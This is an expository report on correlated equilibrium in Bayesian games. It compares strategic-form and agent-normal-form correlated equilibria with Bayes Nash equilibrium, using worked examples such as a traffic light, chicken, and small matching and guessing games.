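# Correlated equilibrium in Bayesian games: strategic-form, agent-normal-form and related definitions compared with Bayes Nash equilibrium

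## Games with private information and correlated equilibrium

In a Bayesian game, each player knows something relevant that the others do not. A bidder at an auction, for example, knows what the painting is worth to her. In a correlated equilibrium, an impartial mediator privately advises each player what to do, and no player has a reason to ignore the advice. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974, and it has one accepted definition for games without private information but several for Bayesian games. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (Fujii, 2025) starts from the fact that an outcome can be an equilibrium under one of these definitions but not under another. The usual benchmark for all of them is Bayes Nash equilibrium, in which there is no mediator and players choose independently, each responding as well as possible to the others.

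### Bayesian games

A Bayesian game has a finite set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$. Each player $i$ has a finite set $A_i$ of actions and a finite set $\Theta_i$ of possible types, where a type represents what the player privately knows. A type profile $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$ lists one type for each player, and the prior $\rho$ is a probability distribution over type profiles that every player knows in advance. Player $i$ earns the payoff $v_i(\theta; a)$ when the type profile is $\theta$ and the players take the action profile $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.

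1. Chance draws $\theta$ from $\rho$, and each player $i$ learns $\theta_i$ and nothing more.
2. Each player chooses an action $a_i$ without seeing the other players' types or actions.
3. Each player receives $v_i(\theta; a)$.

John Harsanyi set out this model in 1967 and 1968. Its most debatable assumption is the common prior. Players with a common prior can still hold different beliefs once play begins. If two oil companies' estimates of a field are correlated, a company with a high estimate will expect its rival's to be high too, while a company with a low estimate will expect its rival's to be low. The assumption rules out only differences of opinion that don't come from differences in information, as Aumann (1987) explains in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Some authors use "game with incomplete information" and "Bayesian game" interchangeably. This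 report follows Fujii (2023), *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, in using "Bayesian game" only for games with a common prior.

An action is a single move, such as bidding 40. A strategy is a full plan, a function $s_i : \Theta_i \to A_i$ that names an action for every type the player might have. The difference in size is large. A player with two actions and ten types has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ strategies. It may seem odd that a player who already knows her type should need a plan for the types she does not have, but the other players do not know her type, and to work out their own best move they have to consider what she would do in each case. If the players follow the strategies $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, player $i$ expects, before learning any type,

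$$\sum_{\theta} \rho(\theta)\, v_i\big(\theta; s_1(\theta_1), \dots, s_n(\theta_n)\big).$$

### Correlated equilibrium when everyone knows the game

If each player has only one possible type, nobody has anything to hide. A strategy is then just an action, and the game is one of complete information. The standard illustration of correlated equilibrium in such a game is a traffic light. Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, gives it these payoffs, with driver 1's first in each cell:

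| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 goes** | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| **Driver 1 stops** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that the light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to see green. A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red, so going earns 4 and stopping would earn 1. A driver who sees red knows that the other is about to go, so stopping earns 3 and going would earn 0. Neither driver wants to disobey, even though nothing forces them to follow the light, and each earns 3.5 on average.

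Without the light, the drivers could still reach a Nash equilibrium, where they choose independently and neither gains by switching alone. In one such equilibrium, driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always stops, and in another the roles are reversed. In the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each goes with probability 1/2. Each driver's average payoff is then 2, and both cars enter the junction a quarter of the time.

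For the general definition, let $\pi$ be a probability distribution over action profiles. The mediator draws $a$ from $\pi$ and privately tells each player $i$ only $a_i$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every function $\phi : A_i \to A_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[v_i(a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[v_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})\big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. The function $\phi$ is a rule for disobeying: when the mediator says $a_i$, play $\phi(a_i)$ instead. The inequality says that no such rule pays if the others obey. This condition is called obedience. At the traffic light, the rule "stop whatever the colour" would cut a driver's average from 3.5 to 2.

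An equivalent version takes the recommendations one at a time. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[v_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - v_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Aumann derives this from what a player believes after hearing the advice. Given $a_i$, the probability that the others heard $a_{-i}$ is $\pi(a_i, a_{-i})$ divided by the total probability of hearing $a_i$. Obedience requires $a_i$ to be a best action under those beliefs, and multiplying by the total probability removes the fraction. The inequalities are linear in $\pi$, so the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set. Nash equilibria are the special case in which $\pi$ is a product of independent distributions, one for each player, and the set of Nash equilibria is not convex in general.

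The traffic light only alternates between two Nash equilibria, but a mediator can sometimes do more, as Aumann's version of the game of chicken shows. Each of two players yields or dares. If both yield, they earn 6 each; if one dares and the other yields, the daring player earns 7 and the yielding player 2; if both dare, they earn 0. The three Nash equilibria give expected payoffs of (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔). Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only their own action. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so the expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from daring. Both players therefore obey, and each expects 5, which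 no lottery over the Nash equilibria can give them both.

This equilibrium requires that each player see only their own advice. If the mediator announced both players' advice publicly, then whenever both were told to yield, each would know that they could get 7 instead of 6 by daring, so the advice would no longer be an equilibrium. This privacy is easy to take for granted under complete information, but when players have types, it is much harder to say what should be kept private.

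### Why the mediator need only recommend actions

A mediator could send messages of any kind, but the revelation principle shows that recommending actions is enough to produce every outcome that is possible in equilibrium. Suppose that a device draws messages $(m_1, \dots, m_n)$ at random and sends $m_i$ to player $i$, and that in equilibrium each player turns the message into an action by some rule $f_i$. Now suppose that a new device draws the same messages, applies the rules itself, and tells player $i$ only the resulting action, $a_i = f_i(m_i)$. If everyone obeys, the distribution of actions is the same as before. Nobody gains by disobeying, because responding to $a_i$ with $\phi(a_i)$ is equivalent to responding to $m_i$ with $\phi(f_i(m_i))$ under the old device, and that deviation was not profitable.

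Extra information can only give players more ways to deviate, so a mediator who wants players to obey loses nothing by withholding whatever they do not need. Aumann's original definition let players learn more than their suggested action, while the 1987 definition does not. Aumann notes that the two are equivalent for practical purposes.

The revelation principle still applies in a Bayesian game, but the form of the mediator's message depends on what the mediator knows. Each player now chooses an action based on both a message and a type. If the mediator does not know the type, it cannot choose the action for the player, so the shortest sufficient message is an entire strategy, which gives an action for each type the player might have. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) makes this reduction explicit. It starts with suggestions that the mediator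 draws independently of the types and that each player combines with her own type. It then matches the resulting equilibria to the correlated equilibria of a complete-information game in which the players choose entire strategies. If the players first report their types, the mediator can again recommend single actions. The revelation principle therefore simplifies each definition of correlated equilibrium in Bayesian games once the mediator's information is specified, but it does not determine which definition to use.

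### Two small games

Two examples isolate the choices involved. Both are small enough to check by hand.

In the **matching game**, each of two players has type 0 or 1, all four pairs of types are equally likely, and each player picks action 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their actions satisfy the relation shown below, and 0 otherwise.

| | Player 2 has type 0 | Player 2 has type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 has type 0** | actions must agree | actions must agree |
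| **Player 1 has type 1** | actions must agree | actions must differ |

The players always receive the same payoff, so their interests do not conflict, and any difficulty comes from their private information. A player of type 0 knows that the actions must agree. A player of type 1 does not know which rule applies, since the other player is equally likely to have either type. If both players choose 0 whatever their types, they win at three of the four type pairs, and their expected payoff is 3/4. In the outcome of interest, they win at all four, and each player's action on its own looks like a fair coin toss. Fujii uses the same pattern of actions, without the payoffs, to distinguish two kinds of mediator.

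In the **guessing game**, player 2 has a single type, picks 1 or 2, and always earns 0, so player 2 will follow any advice at all. Player 1 has type A or type B with equal chance and picks 0, 1 or 2. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Plays 0 | Matches player 2 | Plays 1 or 2 and misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Type B** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the game's target outcome, player 2 picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, type A plays 0, and type B always matches. Each type of player 1 then earns 1/2, which is the most type B can get. Type A gets its 1/2 with certainty, but would also earn 1/2 on average by guessing player 2's action blindly. This tie is deliberate, because it means that learning anything about player 2's action makes guessing better for type A. The game is a simplified variant of one that Fujii constructs, in which player 1 has three types and five actions.

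### What private information leaves open

In the definition for complete information, the mediator draws a profile and shows each player her part of it. When players have types, this definition doesn't specify what the mediator may base the draw on or how much of the result each player sees.

In the matching game, a mediator who knows both types can see whether the actions must agree or differ, and advise accordingly. A mediator who knows neither type has to prepare advice for type 0 and type 1 of each player without knowing whether the exceptional pair has come up. An intermediate case is a mediator who starts without knowing the types and asks the players to report them. A player may then lie about her type to hear different advice, and may also disobey that advice, a temptation that does not arise under complete information. An equilibrium with reports therefore requires truthfulness as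 well as obedience, meaning that no player can gain by lying about her type, whether or not she then follows the advice. Under complete information, as at a traffic light, a recommendation can reveal only what the other player is about to do. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (2009) points out that in a Bayesian game messages may also reveal information about the other players' types, either because the messages reflect outside events that also affect the types or because the players have reported their types.

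In the guessing game, a mediator who doesn't know player 1's type can produce the target outcome by tossing a coin between two sets of instructions. In one, player 2 plays 1 and player 1 has the plan "0 if A, 1 if B". In the other, player 2 plays 2 and player 1 has the plan "0 if A, 2 if B". If player 1 is of type A and sees only the entry for her own type, she always reads "0" and learns nothing about player 2's action. If she sees the whole plan, the entry for type B reveals player 2's action, and she can earn 1 by matching it instead of 1/2 by following her instruction. The mediator draws the same plans with the same probabilities in both cases, so whether the result is an equilibrium depends on whether player 1 can see the instruction for her other type.

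The main definitions answer these questions differently. In a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator does not know the types and gives each player a full plan. In an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator also draws full plans without using the types, but each player sees only the action for her own type. In a communication equilibrium, players report their types and receive recommended actions. In a Bayesian solution, the mediator already knows the types. When every player has only one type, a full plan contains a single action and there is nothing to report, so all four reduce to the single definition used for games with complete information. The mediator cannot enforce anything under any of these definitions, unlike auctioneers and other mechanisms whose decisions bind the participants.

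### Two uses of one name

The literature uses the name "Bayes correlated equilibrium" in two ways. Fujii uses the plural, "Bayes correlated equilibria", for the whole family of extensions to Bayesian games. Other papers use the name for one member of that family, a concept due to Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris in which the mediator may know things that no player knows. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) uses "Bayes-correlated equilibrium" in this narrow sense. So does *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021), which extends the concept to games with several rounds and contrasts a mediator who relies on the players' reports with one who acts as if all-knowing. Here, the plural refers to the family and "Bergemann–Morris BCE" to the single concept.

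Notation also differs between papers. In the auction paper, $\theta$ is an unknown state of the world and $t$ is a player's signal, whereas here $\theta$ is always a type profile and $\omega$ is a state that affects payoffs and may not be revealed by the types. Aumann, writing about complete information, calls pure strategies "actions" and labels them $s$, which here stands for a full plan.

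## Bayes Nash equilibrium and the two ways of rewriting a Bayesian game

Two standard methods turn a Bayesian game into a game of complete information, so that ordinary Nash equilibrium applies. In the strategic form, each player chooses a full plan before learning her type. In the agent normal form, each type counts as a separate player and chooses one action. If players choose independently, both forms lead to the same outcomes, so either can define Bayes Nash equilibrium (BNE). Once a mediator correlates the players' choices, the two forms can lead to different outcomes, so each has its own kind of correlated equilibrium, named after it.

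### The strategic form

The strategic form keeps the players of the original game but replaces their actions with strategies. Player $i$ chooses $s_i$ from $S_i$, the set of all her strategies, and her payoff is what she would expect from these strategies in the original game:

$$V_i(s) = \sum_{\theta} \rho(\theta)\, v_i\big(\theta; s(\theta)\big), \qquad \text{where } s(\theta) = \big(s_1(\theta_1), \dots, s_n(\theta_n)\big).$$

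Nobody has private information in this game, because players choose their strategies before chance draws the types. The types matter only through the payoffs, which are averages over the types. The construction also works if the available actions depend on the type. In *The power of mediators*, Fujii gives each type its own set of actions, and a strategy picks one action from each set.

In the guessing game, player 1 has three actions and two types, which makes $3^2 = 9$ strategies. Player 2 has one type and therefore only two strategies, "pick 1" and "pick 2". Player 2 always earns 0, and player 1's payoffs are:

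| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if A, 0 if B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 if A, 1 if B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 if A, 2 if B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 if A, 0 if B | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 if A, 1 if B | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1 if A, 2 if B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 if A, 0 if B | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 if A, 1 if B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 if A, 2 if B | 0 | 3/4 |

For example, if player 1 uses "0 if A, 1 if B" and player 2 picks 1, type A earns 1/2 for playing 0 and type B earns 1/2 for matching, so the average is 1/2.

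### The agent normal form

In the agent normal form, the players are the pairs $(i, \theta_i)$, one for each type of each original player. Each pair chooses a single action $a_{i,\theta_i}$ from $A_i$. Chance then draws a type profile, and for each $i$ only the pair with the realized type becomes active. The active players' payoffs depend only on what the active players do. The inactive ones receive 0 and have no effect on anyone else. Before the draw, player $(i, \theta_i)$ therefore expects

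$$U_{i,\theta_i}(a) = \sum_{\theta' :\, \theta'_i = \theta_i} \rho(\theta')\, v_i\big(\theta'; (a_{j,\theta'_j})_{j \in N}\big).$$

This form is also called the Selten model, the posterior-lottery model and the population interpretation. As the last name suggests, "bidder 1" in an auction can be pictured as a population of possible bidders, one for each valuation, from which chance selects one to take part.

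The guessing game now has three players instead of two:

| Player | Actions | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (1, A) | 0, 1, 2 | 1/4 for playing 0, 1/2 for matching player 2, 0 for missing |
| (1, B) | 0, 1, 2 | 0 for playing 0, 1/4 for matching player 2, 0 for missing |
| Player 2 | 1, 2 | always 0 |

Player 2 is always active, along with either (1, A) or (1, B). Each of these two is active only half the time, so its payoffs are half of those in the original game. Dividing $U_{i,\theta_i}$ by the probability of the type gives the player's expected payoff conditional on having that type, and does not change which action is best. A type with probability zero earns 0 whatever it does, so neither form restricts its behaviour.

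Both forms allow the same choices. A list that names an action for every pair $(i, \theta_i)$ is also a list of plans, one for each original player, and the guessing game has 18 such lists in either form. The payoffs also match, since adding up $U_{i,\theta_i}$ over player $i$'s types gives $V_i$. The forms differ in who controls the choices. In the strategic form, one player chooses her whole plan, whereas in the agent normal form, a separate player chooses the action for each type and cares only about her own payoff. A player with two actions and ten types becomes one player with 1,024 strategies in the strategic form, or ten players with two actions each in the agent normal form.

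The agent normal form's smaller action sets make it attractive for studying how players learn. In *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015), Hartline and colleagues interpret a Bayesian game as a stochastic game of complete information, and Fujii describes their learning process as taking place in the agent normal form.

### Bayes Nash equilibrium in each form

In the strategic form, each player $i$ draws a plan from a distribution $\sigma_i$ over $S_i$, independently of the other players. The resulting joint distribution is $\sigma(s) = \prod_i \sigma_i(s_i)$. It is a BNE if, for every player $i$ and every strategy $s_i'$,

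$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[V_i(s)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[V_i(s_i', s_{-i})\big].$$

In the agent normal form, each player $(i, \theta_i)$ draws an action from a distribution $\pi_{i,\theta_i}$ over $A_i$, again independently. These distributions are a BNE if, for every $i$, every type $\theta_i$ and every action $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{i,\theta_i}(a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[U_{i,\theta_i}(a_i', a_{-(i,\theta_i)})\big],$$

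where $a_{-(i,\theta_i)}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $(i, \theta_i)$.

Equilibrium in the strategic form requires that no other plan be better for a player on average over all her types, while equilibrium in the agent normal form requires that no other action be better for the one type she has. The lecture notes *bayesian games* call these conditions "ex-ante" and "interim" and state that they are equivalent. The notes also state that Nash's theorem guarantees a BNE whenever the sets of players, actions and types are finite, although computing one, even approximately, can be intractable.

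Fujii states the strategic-form condition with a function $\phi : S_i \to S_i$ in place of the fixed strategy $s_i'$, so the replacement can depend on the plan that the player was going to use, as in the definition of correlated equilibrium. The two conditions are equivalent when plans are independent, because a player then learns nothing about the others' plans from her own. For the same reason, all four main definitions of correlated equilibrium reduce to BNE when players act independently.

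### Equilibria of the two small games

In the matching game, it is a BNE for both players to always play 0, and each earns 3/4 on average. If the other player always plays 0, type 0 wins for certain with 0 and loses for certain with 1, while type 1 wins half the time with either action, so neither type gains by switching.

No BNE of this game does better. To win at all four type pairs, type 0 of player 1 would have to play the same action as both types of player 2, and type 1 of player 1 the same action as type 0 of player 2. All four actions would then be identical, and the players would lose when both have type 1. Every pair of plans therefore loses at at least one type pair, and randomizing only averages over pairs of plans. Some equilibria do worse. If each player tosses a fair coin regardless of her type, either action wins half the time against the other player's coin, so this is also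 a BNE, with a payoff of 1/2.

Someone who saw both types and controlled both actions could win every time. Neither rewritten game includes this benchmark, because the best result in each is the best that a pair of plans can achieve. Fujii gives this as the reason that social welfare guarantees for complete-information games do not carry over directly to Bayesian games.

In the guessing game, any behaviour by player 2 can be part of a BNE. If player 2 always picks 1, both types of player 1 should also pick 1. Type A then earns 1 and type B earns 1/2, so player 1's expected payoff is 3/4. If player 2 picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, type A expects 1/2 from any action. Type B expects 1/4 from guessing 1 or 2 and nothing from playing 0, so type B guesses. Player 1's expected payoff is then (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8. In the strategic form, the two entries for each of the six strategies in which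 type B plays 1 or 2 also average 3/8, and those for each of the other three strategies average less.

Between these cases, type A expects a payoff of $m$ in equilibrium and type B expects $m/2$, where $m$ is the probability of player 2's more likely action. Player 1 therefore expects $3m/4$, which can be anything from 3/8 to 3/4. Type A always expects twice as much as type B, so no BNE produces the game's target outcome, in which both types earn 1/2.

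### Why the two definitions agree

For every BNE under one definition, there is a BNE under the other that gives the same distribution over action profiles at every type profile, although players may randomize differently. In the matching game, a player could toss one coin and play the result whatever her type, which mixes over two of her four strategies, or toss a separate coin for each type, which mixes over all four. Because a player has only one type in any play of the game, and that type plays 0 half the time either way, both methods give the same distribution over her actions.

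The equivalence goes back to Harsanyi's 1967 paper, and Fujii proves a version that also covers approximate equilibria. The proof starts by translating between the forms. Given independent distributions $\sigma_i$ over plans, let $\pi_{i,\theta_i}(a_i)$ be the probability that player $i$'s plan has $a_i$ as its entry for type $\theta_i$. Because the players draw their plans independently,

$$\Pr_{s \sim \sigma}\big(s(\theta) = a\big) = \prod_{i \in N} \pi_{i,\theta_i}(a_i)$$

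for every type profile $\theta$ and action profile $a$, so the outcome is the same. To go in the other direction, let each player draw an action for each of her types separately and combine the results into a plan, so that $\sigma_i(s_i) = \prod_{\theta_i} \pi_{i,\theta_i}(s_i(\theta_i))$.

It remains to show that a player has a profitable deviation in one form exactly when she has one in the other. Hold the other players' behaviour fixed, and write

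$$u_i(\theta_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i} \sim \rho \mid \theta_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_{-i} \sim \sigma_{-i}}\big[v_i(\theta; a_i, s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big]\Big]$$

for what type $\theta_i$ expects from action $a_i$. This number is the same in both forms, since it depends only on how the others act at each of their type profiles. Player $i$'s own plan does not appear in it, because learning her plan tells her nothing about the others' plans. If $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability of type $\theta_i$, the payoff from any plan $s_i$ is therefore

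$$\sum_{\theta_i} \rho_i(\theta_i)\, u_i\big(\theta_i, s_i(\theta_i)\big).$$

Each type has its own term in this sum, and that term contains only the plan's action for that type. Player $i$ can therefore find the best plan by finding the best action for each type separately. So a plan is a best response in the strategic form exactly when every action in it, apart from those for types of probability zero, is a best response in the agent normal form. The same is true of random choices, because a player who randomizes optimally uses only best options, and this proves the equivalence.

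The formula also confirms that the player gains nothing by letting her deviation depend on the plan. Her expected payoff is at most $\sum_{\theta_i} \rho_i(\theta_i) \max_{a_i} u_i(\theta_i, a_i)$ for any function $\phi$, and she already earns this much if each of her types plays a best action.

For approximate equilibria, the equivalence depends on how one measures the gain from deviating. Fujii lets a player gain at most $\epsilon$ in total over all her types, and with this definition the equivalence holds with the same $\epsilon$ in both forms. If instead each player $(i, \theta_i)$ in the agent normal form could separately gain up to $\epsilon$, a strategic-form player with ten types might gain up to $10\epsilon$ by changing all ten actions.

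The proof requires independence only between different players' plans. The players' types need not be independent. An oil company infers its rival's estimate only from its own type, and $u_i$ already accounts for this by conditioning on $\theta_i$. The entries in one player's plan may also depend on each other, as when she tosses one coin for all her types.

### Where the proof fails for correlated plans

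Suppose that a mediator instead draws all the plans together from a joint distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player her own. After hearing $s_i$, player $i$ believes that the others' plans follow the conditional distribution $\sigma(\cdot \mid s_i)$. What type $\theta_i$ expects from action $a_i$ becomes

$$u_i(\theta_i, a_i \mid s_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i} \sim \rho \mid \theta_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_{-i} \sim \sigma(\cdot \mid s_i)}\big[v_i(\theta; a_i, s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big]\Big].$$

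This expression depends on the whole plan, including the entries for types that the player does not have. The best action for one type can therefore depend on the recommendation for another type, so the problem no longer splits into a separate choice for each type. In the agent normal form, player $(i, \theta_i)$ hears only $s_i(\theta_i)$ and averages over all the plans that share this entry. One direction of the equivalence still holds. If no deviation based on the whole plan is profitable, then no deviation based on a single entry is profitable either, but the converse can fail.

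An example from Fujii shows how. Player 1 has two equally likely types, and player 2 has one type. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2's action and 0 otherwise, whatever her type, and player 2 always earns 0. The mediator picks one of these four rows with equal probability:

| Player 1's action if first type | Player 1's action if second type | Player 2's action |
|---|---|---|
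| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 learns nothing about player 2's action from either entry of her plan alone. If she sees only a 0 for her own type, player 2 is still equally likely to play 0 or 1, so she expects 1/2 from either action and has no reason to disobey. If she sees both entries, she can match player 2's action every time and earn 1 instead of 1/2, because player 2 plays 0 when the entries are equal and 1 when they differ.

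Now suppose the mediator picks each of the three entries by a separate coin toss. The players' plans are independent, so player 1 learns nothing about player 2's plan even from her own full plan, and obeying is a BNE. An observer who recorded only types and actions could not distinguish this mediator from the one who uses the table, because in both cases all four pairs of actions are equally likely for each type of player 1.

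## Strategic-form and agent-normal-form correlated equilibria

Strategic-form correlated equilibria (SFCE) and agent-normal-form correlated equilibria (ANFCE) are both probability distributions over profiles of plans. A mediator draws a profile $s$ from a distribution $\sigma$ without using the players' types. Player $i$ then sees her whole plan $s_i$ in an SFCE, but only the entry $s_i(\theta_i)$ for her actual type in an ANFCE. The definitions are otherwise the same, so any difference in their equilibrium outcomes comes from what players can infer from the rest of their plans.

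### Obeying a plan and obeying an entry

The distribution $\sigma$ is an SFCE if, for every player $i$ and every function $\phi_{SF} : S_i \to S_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i(\theta; s(\theta))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i\big(\theta;\, \phi_{SF}(s_i)(\theta_i),\, s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})\big)\big].$$

It is an ANFCE if, for every player $i$ and every function $\phi : \Theta_i \times A_i \to A_i$,

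$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i(\theta; s(\theta))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i\big(\theta;\, \phi(\theta_i, s_i(\theta_i)),\, s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})\big)\big].$$

The left-hand sides are identical and give player $i$'s expected payoff when everyone obeys. The right-hand sides give player $i$'s expected payoff when only player $i$ disobeys.

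| | SFCE | ANFCE |
|---|---|---|
| **Player $i$ sees** | the plan $s_i$ | the action $s_i(\theta_i)$ |
| **A deviation turns** | a plan into another plan | a type and its recommended action into another action |
| **Type $\theta_i$ ends up playing** | $\phi_{SF}(s_i)(\theta_i)$ | $\phi(\theta_i, s_i(\theta_i))$ |
| **Deviation rules for player 1 in the guessing game** | $9^9 = 387{,}420{,}489$ | $3^6 = 729$ |

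Every SFCE is also an ANFCE. A player who sees her whole plan can ignore the entries for her other types, so she can copy any ANFCE deviation $\phi$ by setting $\phi_{SF}(s_i)(\theta_i) = \phi(\theta_i, s_i(\theta_i))$. Both deviations give her the same expected payoff, so if $\phi$ were profitable, $\phi_{SF}$ would be too, but an SFCE has no profitable deviations. The same argument shows that every $\epsilon$-SFCE is an $\epsilon$-ANFCE. Since every finite Bayesian game has a Bayes Nash equilibrium (BNE) and every BNE is an SFCE, both kinds of correlated equilibrium exist in every finite Bayesian game.

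To see why the converse fails, it helps to break the conditions into small pieces. Let

$$G_i(s_i, \theta_i, a_i') = \sum_{\theta_{-i}} \sum_{s_{-i}} \rho(\theta)\,\sigma(s_i, s_{-i})\,\big[v_i(\theta; a_i', s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})) - v_i(\theta; s_i(\theta_i), s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big].$$

This is what player $i$ gains, on average over the whole game, if she switches to $a_i'$ only when she has received the plan $s_i$ and has type $\theta_i$. An SFCE requires

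$$G_i(s_i, \theta_i, a_i') \le 0 \quad \text{for every } s_i,\ \theta_i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

In an ANFCE, type $\theta_i$ cannot distinguish between plans that recommend the same action to her, so the condition adds up the gains over all such plans:

$$\sum_{s_i :\, s_i(\theta_i) = a_i} G_i(s_i, \theta_i, a_i') \le 0 \quad \text{for every } \theta_i,\ a_i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

If every term in a sum is at most zero, so is the sum, which proves the inclusion again. But the sum can also be at most zero when one of its terms is positive. Switching would then benefit the player after one plan and hurt them at least as much after another, so a player who cannot tell the two plans apart has no reason to switch.

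Both sets of inequalities are linear in $\sigma$, so the set of equilibria under each definition is convex. For a player with two actions and ten types, the SFCE definition requires 10,240 inequalities, one for each of her 1,024 plans at each of her ten types, while the ANFCE definition requires only 20.

### The guessing game under each definition

The mediator produces the guessing game's target outcome by tossing a fair coin between two profiles:

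| Probability | Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 if A, 1 if B | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 if A, 2 if B | 2 |

This distribution is an ANFCE. Type A always sees a 0 and learns nothing, so she expects 1/2 whether she obeys or guesses. Type B already earns the most she can, and player 2 earns 0 whatever happens.

It is not an SFCE, because type A can now infer player 2's action from type B's entry. Player 1 can raise their average payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 by replacing "0 if A, 1 if B" with "1 if A, 1 if B", and "0 if A, 2 if B" with "2 if A, 2 if B".

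The gains $G_1$ show why the ANFCE condition does not detect this. If type A switches from 0 to 1 after the plan "0 if A, 1 if B", her payoff changes by $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot (1 - \tfrac12) = \tfrac18$. The same switch after "0 if A, 2 if B" changes her payoff by $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot (0 - \tfrac12) = -\tfrac18$. The ANFCE condition uses only the sum of these two changes, which is 0.

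In the four-row example, separate coin tosses led to the same behaviour as the mediator's table and were an SFCE. Here the mediator cannot obtain an SFCE by preparing the plans differently. Type A has to play 0 with certainty and type B has to match with certainty, so each action of player 2 can go with only one plan for player 1. The mediator's distribution over plans is therefore the only one that produces the target outcome, and since it is not an SFCE, no SFCE produces that outcome.

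The target outcome is one of four arrangements that differ in which types of player 1 learn player 2's action. All four are ANFCEs in which player 2 picks 1 or 2 with equal probability.

| Who learns player 2's action | Plan if player 2 picks 1 | Plan if player 2 picks 2 | Type A expects | Type B expects | SFCE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither type | 0 if A, 1 if B | 0 if A, 1 if B | 1/2 | 1/4 | Yes |
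| Only type B | 0 if A, 1 if B | 0 if A, 2 if B | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| Only type A | 1 if A, 1 if B | 2 if A, 1 if B | 1 | 1/4 | No |
| Both types | 1 if A, 1 if B | 2 if A, 2 if B | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |

Seeing the whole plan does no harm when neither entry contains information or when both contain the same information. A problem arises when one type's entry contains information useful to the other type.

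By mixing the four arrangements, a mediator can give type A any expected payoff from 1/2 to 1 and, independently, give type B any expected payoff from 1/4 to 1/2. No ANFCE goes outside these limits, because type A can secure 1/2 by playing 0 and type B can secure 1/4 by making the likelier guess. SFCEs give a much smaller set of payoff pairs. After reading her plan, player 1 has the same belief about player 2's action whichever type she turns out to be, so type A's expected payoff is exactly twice type B's in every SFCE, as in every BNE. Player 1's average payoff over both types can be anything from 3/8 to 3/4 under all three definitions, so the range of that average doesn't distinguish them.

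### How close a near miss is

Player 1 can gain 1/4 by disobeying in the target outcome, so the outcome is an approximate SFCE only for $\epsilon$ of at least 1/4. This error measure lets a player revise all her plans at once. An alternative counts only the gain from replacing a single plan with another. Both measures give the same exact equilibria, but the choice matters a great deal for approximate ones. Fujii shows that the single-plan measure can be almost meaningless when players have many plans.

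Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the mediator draws every player's plan uniformly at random. A player with 1,024 plans receives each one with probability 1/1,024, so she gains at most 1/1,024 on average by changing her response to one plan alone. If the error counts only changes to one plan at a time, the random advice is an approximate equilibrium with an error below 0.001 in every such game. This is true even if each player earns 1 for playing action 1 and 0 for playing action 0. In that game, following the advice earns 1/2 on average, while always playing action 1 earns 1. Fujii's measure counts the full gain of 1/2.

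### A device that knows nothing about the types

In the physical interpretation of an SFCE, a correlation device sends each player a private signal, and the signals may be correlated with one another but not with the types. Françoise Forges (1988), in *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games With Incomplete Information*, calls the concept normal-form correlated equilibrium and defines it as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player gets a private output from such a device before the original game begins. The device needs no input from the players, and nobody has to check who they are.

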